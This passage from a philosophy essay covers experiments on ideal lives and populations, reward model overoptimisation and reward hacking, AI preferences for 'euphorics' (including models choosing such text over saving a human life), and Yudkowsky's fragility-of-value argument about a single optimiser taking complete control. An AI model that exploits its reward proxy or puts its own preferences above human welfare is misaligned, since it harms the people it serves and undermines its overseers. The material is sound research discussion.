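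With 24 students, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 per cent. The reversal also creates a bias in the other direction, because the machine is now the status quo. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would mean losing the only friends and family these people had ever known. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still points to status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

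Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by using a case in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without knowing about the switches, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. About 55 per cent of students said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of this 40-point change to removing irrelevant features from Nozick's scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo. On Weijers's figures, then, most of the change came from something other than balancing the status quo, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their present lives.

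In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out that life in Boris's machine is also far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone who values both pleasure and reality could recommend the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland therefore rewrote the case to make both lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A hedonist should say that the choice makes no difference, but only one of the 73 said so when explaining their answer.

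Rowland's experiment works like Hooker's test for whether something belongs on the list of goods. It gives good evidence that people count contact with reality as a good, but it doesn't show how much they value it, since even the slightest preference for reality would settle a choice between equally happy lives. Weijers's result gives a rough idea of how people weigh reality against enjoyment, because about half of his students thought a vastly more enjoyable life was worth the loss of reality. De Brigard's students also chose as if both reality and enjoyment mattered, since many more of them stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

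People seem to value reality partly for the contact it gives them with other people. In a later survey, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 people would accept a place in a machine. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent accepted. But a hedonist can also explain the increase, because reality is less pleasant without loved ones.

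The people inside these machines have apparent friends, make apparent decisions and sometimes feel grief, so none of the machines contains anything like hedonium. People who accept such a life might still refuse a loop of pure pleasure that includes no apparent friends or decisions.

### Happy and unhappy worlds

Some researchers have asked people about whole populations, which is closer to choosing between possible futures. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing.

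This might mean they gave suffering extra weight, or only that they thought torture was more intense than love. Caviola and colleagues therefore told another group that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average requirement fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51. People thus seem to give suffering modest extra weight on average, though many give it none.

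The researchers also varied intensity on a scale from −100 to +100. Participants read that +1 was very mild happiness and +100 the greatest bliss imaginable, with matching levels of suffering below zero. The last column below shows how many happy people a straight-line function would require if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average requirement | Straight-line function |
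|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% happy | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | just under 1% |

Participants took intensity into account, but far less than they would have if their judgements were linear in it. They wanted most people to be happy even when the happiness was a hundred times as strong as the suffering. When the suffering was a hundred times as strong as the happiness, they accepted a world that a classical utilitarian would consider terrible. They seem to have judged mostly by how many people were happy and how many were suffering. A hedonist could call this an error, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary people's judgements are linear once they understand the scale.

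The answers also depend on the question. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey about pushing a button to create a new world. On average, people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with about three to one for the 76 per cent figure. People may demand a higher ratio when they would be responsible for the suffering.

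Participants thought that adding a person in perfect bliss made a world better by about as much as adding a person in extreme misery made it worse. Both effects were larger in an empty world than in one with ten billion people, which a bounded function or an average view would predict but the total view would not.

Another experiment came closer to extreme futures by asking participants to compare pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, the second always ten times as large as the first. Within each pair, everyone was equally happy, equally unhappy or exactly neutral. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly preferring the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly preferring the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

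| Population sizes | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

People slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, and the median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. On the total view, both answers are badly wrong. But ratings of neutral civilisations fell in much the same way as size increased, so people may have been reacting mainly to size. At every size, people leaned further towards the larger civilisation when its inhabitants were happy than when they were neutral.

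The researchers told participants to assume many Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, and excluded anyone who didn't accept this, but several participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. It is hard to stop people from considering side effects by stipulating that there are none, and the same worry applies to questions about eternal youth and machines that never break. More strangely, the median ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100 people rather than zero. Some participants probably answered a different question from the one the researchers intended.

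Reinstein, who summarised two expert reviews of the work for The Unjournal, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. Participants in most of the experiments described here were Americans recruited online and paid less than a dollar, and many had probably never considered such questions.

Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average welfare. This bears on the argument about which intuitions to trust, because Beckstead's objection to average utilitarianism assumed that everyone is confident that adding suffering people to a hell makes it worse. Many people's first reactions lacked this intuition, which philosophers treat as settled. Participants' preference for the population with the better total became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

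## Reward models pushed past the judgements they were trained on

AI developers fit a function to people's judgements and then search for whatever it scores highest, whereas psychologists who ask people about ideal lives usually stop once they have the answers. This function, called a reward model, is a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. Because it is a program, researchers can push it to extremes and measure what goes wrong, which nobody can do with the total view.

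### From choices to scores

Training usually has five steps:

1. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. The reward model gives the answers scores, a and b.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person prefers A: 1/(1 + e^(b − a)).
4. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.
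5. They optimise the language model for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, it writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

A gap of 1 means people prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 per cent. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons don't determine which scores count as good. Large gaps are also hard to measure. At a gap of 10, people prefer A 99.995 per cent of the time, and at 20 they are even closer to unanimous. Unless the data include answers of intermediate quality, no realistic number of comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two gaps. Hooker's paired lives had the same weakness, since they showed that more of a good is better but not how much better.

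### A true score that rises and then falls

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

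At first both rose. With more optimisation the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by KL divergence, which captures how far the language model's answers have moved from the ones it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

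The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.25, sampling 147 answers gives d = 2 and R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is the peak. A score of 1 is one standard deviation above the language model's average score before optimisation.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
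| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 trillion | 26.6 | 5.16 | −1.50 |

The curve has the same form as V = x(1 − x/200), but d measures how hard someone has searched rather than the amount of a good. The last two rows are themselves extrapolations. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, but did not test it beyond that.

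Best-of-n sampling selects from answers the original language model could already have written, so the gold score falls only because the search picks out rare answers that the proxy overrates. One riddle was about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy's top-scoring one was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

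Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would not make the score fall. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The effect was smaller with larger proxies. A penalty on KL divergence had no more effect on the gold score than stopping early.

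### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, so the problem also occurs without an explicit value function.

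However, the true score doesn't have to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that is always 5 points too high still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the answers that a search would find.

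The amount of human data also limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their mathematical model, the comparisons say nothing about the quality of answers that nobody compared, so the best policy is to pick the best of the answers that somebody did. The expected best of m draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log m. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the possible improvement by about 41 per cent, and doubling it would take a trillion.

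The experiment used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, and log M explained 99.0 per cent. If the two curves agree at both ends of the tested range, the square-root curve predicts 2.7 times the improvement seen across that range at a trillion comparisons, and the log curve predicts 3.4 times. Tests on the larger proxies favour the square root, though the gold labels came from a model and not from people.

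Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues' formula implies the same pattern. If k rounds cover a fixed total distance d, they add βd log k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd and the tenth only 0.11βd.

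*PIRA* (2025) reviews other remedies, including limits on how far training can move the language model, estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, and ensembles that combine several reward models. An ensemble resembles the proposal to collect many value functions and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Ensembles protect only partially, since reward models that learned from the same comparisons can share mistakes.

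### Straight lines and constants

How a network errs far from its training data depends partly on its design. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so far enough out in any direction the function becomes a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that this happens soon after inputs leave the training range, for very wide two-layer networks trained under particular conditions. Experiments found the same behaviour in networks of other depths and widths.

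Suppose such a network is trained on lives with x between 0 and 1, with labels from the bounded function V = 100x/(100 + x). If it continues at the function's slope at x = 1, which is 0.98, it will score a life at x = 1,000,000 at about 980,000, when the correct value is about 100. If the labels come from V = x(1 − x/200) instead, it will give about 990,000, when the correct value is about −5 billion. Under either function, the network ends up close to V = x. This is a result of using ReLU units, so it isn't evidence that human judgements favour unbounded value. A network whose units level off would have supported the opposite conclusion.

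*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which is the average label for a network trained to minimise squared error. If the training lives were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network would score a life at x = 1,000,000 at about 0.5, below many ordinary lives. Unlike a bounded function, this comes close to giving no judgement of unfamiliar lives, and an agent that maximised the score would have little reason to leave the familiar range.

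The two results are compatible because an input can be far from the data in different ways. A typical network's last step multiplies a set of features by weights and adds a constant. Making an input larger can make the features larger, and the score then grows linearly. An input that is strange but not large may activate few features, which leaves little except the constant. This drift toward the constant is only a tendency, and an optimiser searches for exceptions to it.

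Neither result is much evidence of how a reward model would score a description of hedonium. Such a model reads text, and "a life with a million times more pleasure" is ordinary text, a short phrase made of common words, even though the world it describes is far outside the familiar range.

### Noticing when features separate

Stuart Armstrong, who raised the semantic problem with hedonium, has proposed that an AI should watch for when its concepts stop applying. Like Alexander, he treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of correlated features. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he uses the term model splintering for cases where such features stop being correlated, and reward splintering for cases where the AI's reward also depends on the labels concerned. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the remedy, the ability to carry a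 concept or goal safely from the context that defined it into a more general one.

This differs from ordinary extrapolation because the AI keeps track of the separate features. Suppose pleasure and meaning went together in its training data, and it then finds a plan that raises pleasure but destroys meaning. A standard reward model returns one number for the plan. Armstrong's AI would notice that "happiness" now has at least two possible extensions and ask people which they meant. Where people can no longer give useful feedback, it would extend the concept on its own, much as people already do when their own concepts split.

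*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) offers some evidence that detection can work. It describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It also compares eight overoptimised answers with eight normal ones and finds clear differences in the language model's internal activity. The sample is small and the comparison does not test Armstrong's method, but it suggests that a system might hold information about the split that the score leaves out.

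Asking people should work well for apologies, because a person can see that the answer is useless. It works less well when the AI asks whether pleasure without memory or friendship still counts as happiness, since people disagree about that even after years of thought. Where feedback is unavailable, the AI would be extrapolating people's habits for revising their concepts instead of the concepts themselves. Those habits also formed in the familiar range, although they may carry over better than a fitted curve.

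### What models rate above everything else

In *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, Richard Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the AI's own preferences in place of human ones. They showed each language model pairs of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a utility function to the answers, then searched for "euphorics", inputs that the model would prefer as strongly as possible.

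The best texts describe quiet pleasures. One for the model Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and good friends. The best images look like static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. In contrived choices, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* reports that some models prefer a cosy afternoon to curing cancer, and warns that blindly maximising AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

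By human standards this is a degenerate extreme. It is harder to say whether it is an error by the model's own standards, because there is no gold score for a model's wellbeing. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the optimisation used only choices between A and B. But the euphoric images also raised the models' self-reported happiness, made their writing more cheerful, and made them less likely to end a conversation. Ren takes this as a sign that wellbeing is a robust construct. In Gao's experiments, by contrast, the gold score eventually fell. However, all of Ren's measures come from the same network, so an input that distorts one could easily distort the others.

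Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, accepts that the study found graded internal states that respond consistently to events. However, the correlation between the fitted utilities and the self-reports averaged only 0.47 across 42 models. Williams also argues that the states could be preferences, beliefs about feelings, or part of playing a character, without anything that functions like pleasure. Pleasure should make a system seek more of what caused it, and Williams finds weaker evidence that the states do this. Gioino reports that models given repeated choices came to pick the euphoric option most of the time. This is relevant evidence, but a system with a strong preference and no pleasure would behave the same way.

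Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what the models did in a virtual environment. They found a reliable correlation between the two but remain unsure whether they measured welfare.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions and decide when to stop. Stroganov told them to make themselves happier in some runs and better in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Two Claude models stopped in every run, Claude Opus 4.5 usually within three rounds, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. Stopping depended more on the model than on the goal, so it probably reflects a habit from training and is little evidence of how much happiness a model would choose, whereas Hornsey's participants stated their choice as a number.

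### The missing gold score

Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall because they had decided in advance what would count as gold. If they had tracked only the proxy score, they would have seen steady improvement. Someone who applies a value function to a galaxy of hedonium likewise gets a very high number and has no second score to compare it with.

Even in the experiments, the gold score differs from what people want. From 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy selected a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between the labels and human intent, which their method can't measure.

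A hedonist can also reply that ordinary judgements are the proxy and hedonism is the gold score, much as Alexander's utilitarian and believer could each call the other's standard the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the gold score when they designed their experiment, but nobody can do that for ethics. Nobody can estimate α and β for a moral theory to find out how far it is safe to follow, either, because that would require gold scores for cases at several distances from ordinary life.

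## Boredom removed: the argument from the complexity of value

Philosophers have no gold score to check a moral theory against. But in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a well-known argument that almost any simple theory would fail if a powerful enough agent followed it. He imagines a mind with every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

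Yudkowsky also imagines a similar case, a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything outside it. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either, and so becomes its own experience machine. Another agent makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he doesn't quite know whether such an agent is possible. He concludes that a future that doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but thinks such a galaxy will exist only if some agent wants it.

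The argument combines three claims. The first, complexity of value, is that the things people care about can't be reduced to one or a few simple quantities. The second, fragility of value, is that losing one of these things can destroy most of a future's worth. The third is that strong optimisation will bring about such a loss, because an agent will give up any good that its value function leaves out if this gains it slightly more of what the function includes. Someone could accept complexity and reject fragility by holding, for example, that people care about fifty things and that losing one removes about a fiftieth of a future's worth.

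### Why people want so many things

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* measures complexity by how much information a value function contains. Suppose programmers had to finish an AI's value function in advance, and the AI could learn nothing more from people afterwards. If value is complex, only a long function would lead the AI to act acceptably. *Complexity of value*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, applies this to Frankena's list of goods and claims that no single page of code could capture it.

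Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced many separate desires, such as hunger, lust and curiosity, rather than the single goal of reproducing. People now satisfy these desires for their own sake, which is why they enjoy sex even when they use contraception.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. This is a fair answer, but evolution explains only why people have many motives, not whether there are many goods. Selection presumably also made people ready to hate outsiders, and few would call that a good. A hedonist can say that evolution gave us many sources of one good, pleasure.

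Arbital argues against reducing one good to another in this way, for example by treating freedom as only a means to happiness. Freedom usually helps people to be happy, but an agent that cared only about happiness would keep looking for better means. It would end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, which need no freedom. A hedonist can reply, as with hedonium, that such brains would be the best use of matter.

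### Why people don't tire of breathing

*In Praise of Boredom*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities most important to preserve. But boredom must allow some repetition, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. Yudkowsky exempts basic processes that people can't avoid repeating, if more interesting activities depend on them. He also exempts very general activities, such as thinking, that allow an immense range of specific possibilities.

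People should look for an intermediate degree of novelty, where an activity is new if it can teach them something they haven't already learned. Playing one level of a video game forever fails this test, even if the shade of the pixels changes each time.

Whether something is repetitive can also depend on how closely one looks. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that is never bored, because every game is different. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code and sees that it runs the same evaluation and sorting routines at every move. He admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence would make his own thinking seem repetitive in the same way, but he thinks a mind could reasonably exempt such routines from boredom too.

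A value function that includes boredom therefore needs a definition of novelty, which has minimal instances of its own. If novelty means learning something one doesn't know, an agent could let a mind prove a theorem, erase its memory and let it prove the theorem again, forever. To prevent this, the function has to take into account what the mind used to know. One reader of the post points out that interest in old pleasures returns, so eating strawberries every six months might stay enjoyable. If that were enough to prevent boredom, an agent could satisfy the function by repeating a cycle of about 180 pleasures, one per day.

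Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom. He argued that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion for the status, not for what they would learn from it. Another reader replied that such people's lives still change from year to year, and that they would find a life as repetitive as one video game level unbearable. Both could be right, since people may want variety without wanting a steady supply of insights. A third reader mentioned people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. An agent that used Yudkowsky's definition might take away the familiar pleasures that such people value most.

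### Exploring without getting bored

Yudkowsky agrees that intelligent agents explore, but expects an efficient agent to stop once further searching isn't worth the resources it uses. He is answering the suggestion that we may not need to put boredom into a value function, because any intelligent agent has to try new things to find out whether they are better.

Suppose an agent has a million days and an activity worth 10 a day. A day spent searching for a better activity yields nothing itself but raises the value of every later day, by 1 the first time, 1/2 the second, 1/4 the third, and so on. Searching is worthwhile as long as the improvement, multiplied by the number of days left, exceeds the value of the day the agent gives up. The agent therefore searches for 17 days and repeats the best activity for the other 999,983. With a billion days, it would search for 27.

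An agent in a changing world might need to keep exploring to find better means to its ends, but it could leave that work to machines with no experiences. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever found, while unconscious AIs search for a better one.

A very intelligent agent would use its present value function to decide whether to rewrite that function, and by that function endless repetition is best. This counts against some people's expectation that the agent would notice that the repetition is worthless and rewrite the function. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky makes much the same point as Broome did about bridges, that we can discover false beliefs through contact with reality, but not mistaken value functions. A moral realist can reply that the agent might discover a moral fact, but would also have to argue that the discovery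 would change what the agent wants.

### One budget and three goods

Whether the loss of novelty is a disaster depends on how it combines with other goods. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to divide among pleasure (p), novelty (n) and contact with reality (r). Its function ignores novelty and treats the other two alike, so it spends half on each of them. We can score the result by three possible versions of true value:

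| True value | Best possible score | Agent's score | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p × n × r | 0.037 | 0 | 100% |
| √p + √n + √r | 1.732 | 1.414 | 18% |
| p + n + r | 1 | 1 | 0% |

All three versions count novelty as a good, so the agent makes the same mistake in each. The mistake eliminates all value only if the goods are multiplied together.

A longer list of goods makes the contrast sharper. If there are 20 goods and the agent ignores one, it still loses everything when value is the product of the goods, but only 2.5 per cent when value is the sum of their square roots. If goods add up in this way, complexity makes value less fragile, because the more goods there are, the less it matters to lose one.

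The percentages also depend on the scale. Squaring the sum of square roots doesn't change which division is better, but it turns 1.732 and 1.414 into 3 and 2, so the loss is a third instead of 18 per cent. One would have to ask which gambles between these futures are worth taking to settle which figure is right.

Consciousness is the best candidate for a good that multiplies the value of the others, because if nobody experiences anything, it is hard to see who benefits from the other goods. Novelty is a weaker candidate. The first run of the replayed experience was wonderful and the later runs feel the same, so it would be strange if they made the whole worthless. A function could treat the two differently, for example by multiplying consciousness by a sum of the other goods. Moore's principle of organic unities allows this, and Yudkowsky says only that losing some single goods would destroy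 all value.

Getting the weights somewhat wrong does far less harm than leaving a good out, even on the most fragile version, where value is the product. Suppose the agent includes all three goods but overrates pleasure. If it divides its budget into 0.4 for pleasure and 0.3 for each of the others, it loses 3 per cent of the achievable value. If it spends half on pleasure and a quarter on each of the others, it loses 16 per cent.

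### A face without nostrils

The AI researcher Katja Grace is unconvinced by Yudkowsky's examples. According to Carlsmith, she thinks they show quite specific ways for values to be slightly different, since each mind lacks some good entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A person writing a definition might leave them out, but a neural network that has learned from many pictures would probably get them roughly right. A network that learned human values from examples might similarly give some goods slightly the wrong weight instead of omitting them.

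Yudkowsky pictures small errors differently. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and predicts that value would fall off rapidly as the description mutated. That is plausible for a computer program, where changing one bit can turn a plus into a minus, but changing one of a neural network's weights by 1 per cent usually makes little difference. So one has to say what counts as a small error before asking whether small errors are disastrous.

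The main reply to Grace is that a network may recognise ordinary faces very well and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. When researchers search for the image that a network responds to most strongly, they often get noise, and the images that language models most preferred in Ren's study looked like static. A network that had learned what ordinary good lives are like might be just as unreliable at identifying the best possible life.

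This reply works against an agent that searches for the highest score, but not against one that only tries to produce typical good lives. Such an agent would miss anything better than the best of ordinary life, but a universe of typical good lives would still be far better than the same experience repeated forever.

Grace also questions whether an AI would be able to make its mistakes permanent. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, and the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept up with the damage.

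### How much optimisation it takes

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen. Two value functions may agree about the options people ordinarily consider but be unrelated across all possible arrangements of matter. The arrangement that scores highest on one function would then, on average, score no better on the other than a random arrangement, and random arrangements are worth almost nothing.

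Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a value function must be exactly right, because someone still needs to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. In the budget example, it breaks down only in part. An agent that ignores novelty still provides pleasure and contact with reality, so its choices aren't random.

An agent with limited power may do little harm even if goods multiply. Suppose the world starts with the best division of the budget, a third for each good, and the agent moves some of novelty's share to the other two equally. With true value as the product, the losses are:

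| Part of novelty's share moved | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

Carlsmith suspects that fragility requires fairly extreme optimisation when two value functions are similar, as with average and total utilitarianism, because mildly optimising for either often leads to similar acts. If the functions are different enough, mild optimisation is sufficient. For example, someone who mildly optimises for paperclips still produces very little of what people care about. Yudkowsky's bored and unbored minds fall between these cases, which is one reason his example is hard to judge.

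### Other people's ideal futures

If small differences in values are disastrous, people should fear one another's ideal futures too. Hanson similarly argues that future humans may have values very different from ours. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. If either would make a future worthless, Yudkowsky should regard these friends much as he regards a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky and these friends might come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended that prediction.

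Carlsmith asks whether even classical utilitarians would split into groups with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, "hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc". In the toy model of hedonium, suppose the fixed cost is 100 and the budget is a million. Ada, who values an experience at its intensity w, makes 5,000 experiences of intensity 10. Ben, who values it at w², makes a single experience of intensity 1,000. Ada and Ben agree that only pleasure matters and that more intense pleasure is better, yet by Ada's standard Ben's universe is worth only 2 per cent of hers. By Ben's standard, Ada's universe is worth half of his.

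Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make a person distrust her own later self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, and thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. He traces much of the problem to the assumption that a single agent gains complete control and optimises as hard as it can. People with different values already live together, partly because laws and other checks on power stop any of them from imposing their own ideal world on the rest.

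One of Carlsmith's readers adds that population growth keeps bringing in people who don't share our values, and that this doesn't seem to be bad for us. This is good evidence that small differences in values are harmless when power is divided, but weak evidence about what would happen if someone could rearrange galaxies. Dividing power also doesn't guarantee a good result. If many agents share the universe and each wants to make a different office supply, the result may be more varied than a universe of paperclips but hardly more valuable.

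Some values might also be easy to satisfy. A person who mainly wants her family to be comfortable needs few resources, and could leave other galaxies to people with larger ambitions. Carlsmith calls the assumption that most human values work like this convenient. He also asks why, if such values make people compatible with each other, designers couldn't give an AI values that level off in the same way.

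### The digits of pi

Forbidding repetition would not be enough to repair a mind without boredom. An agent could follow that rule by computing the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating pattern, or by producing static that never repeats. As Carlsmith notes, a future filled with either would still lack what people care about.

These cases also show that the complexity of a value function differs from the complexity of the world it recommends. A short program can print any number of digits of pi, so by Yudkowsky's measure they contain little information. Static contains about as much information as anything its size can, and is equally worthless. His account of novelty handles both cases fairly well, because static has no pattern to learn and someone who knows the rule for pi learns almost nothing of interest from another digit.

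Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, objects to assuming that complex values must lead to complex outcomes. A function with many terms can still rank a very simple world highest. When an agent added up a pluralist's goods as p + n + r, for example, the best world contained only whichever good took the fewest resources. Simple values can also lead to complex outcomes, as when the aim of winning at Go leads to intricate games.

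Someone who dislikes the endless loop can reject p + n + r because it allows that result, but their reason is then the judgement that the loop is bad, not the number of things people value. That judgement may well be right, but it is a direct reaction to a case far outside the familiar range, the kind of reaction that Broome distrusts. So even if value is complex, we still have to choose between trusting such reactions and trusting a theory.

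### A narrow target

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a related argument about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay *No easy eutopia*, compares reaching such a future to an expedition to an uninhabited island. On what they call the easy eutopia view, the island is large, so a society could reach a near-best future without aiming at a very specific idea of one. The essay argues that the island is small and therefore harder to reach.

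Their reasoning resembles the first row of the budget table. Future people will face many questions on which reasonable moral views disagree, and getting just one wrong could lose most of the achievable value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* therefore represents the value of a future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each between 0 and 1. If nine are 1 and one is 0.1, the future achieves 10 per cent of the best possible value. If all ten are 0.9, it achieves 35 per cent. If value were the average of the factors, both futures would achieve about 90 per cent.

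The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for multiplying. Multiplication is plausible for some pairs of factors, such as the number of lives and how good they are, because a vast population adds no value if every life is neutral. It is less clear that getting the balance between art and science wrong would scale down the value of everything else. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks which moral views are "fussy", meaning roughly that only a narrow range of futures satisfies them. He considers views that set an upper limit on value separately from those that don't.

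People can still hit a small target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers set out to build them. Evolution also produced wings, despite the enormous number of useless genomes. But in both cases failure was easy to detect, since a bad aircraft doesn't fly. A society that had lost nine-tenths of what it could have achieved might be content and not notice the loss.

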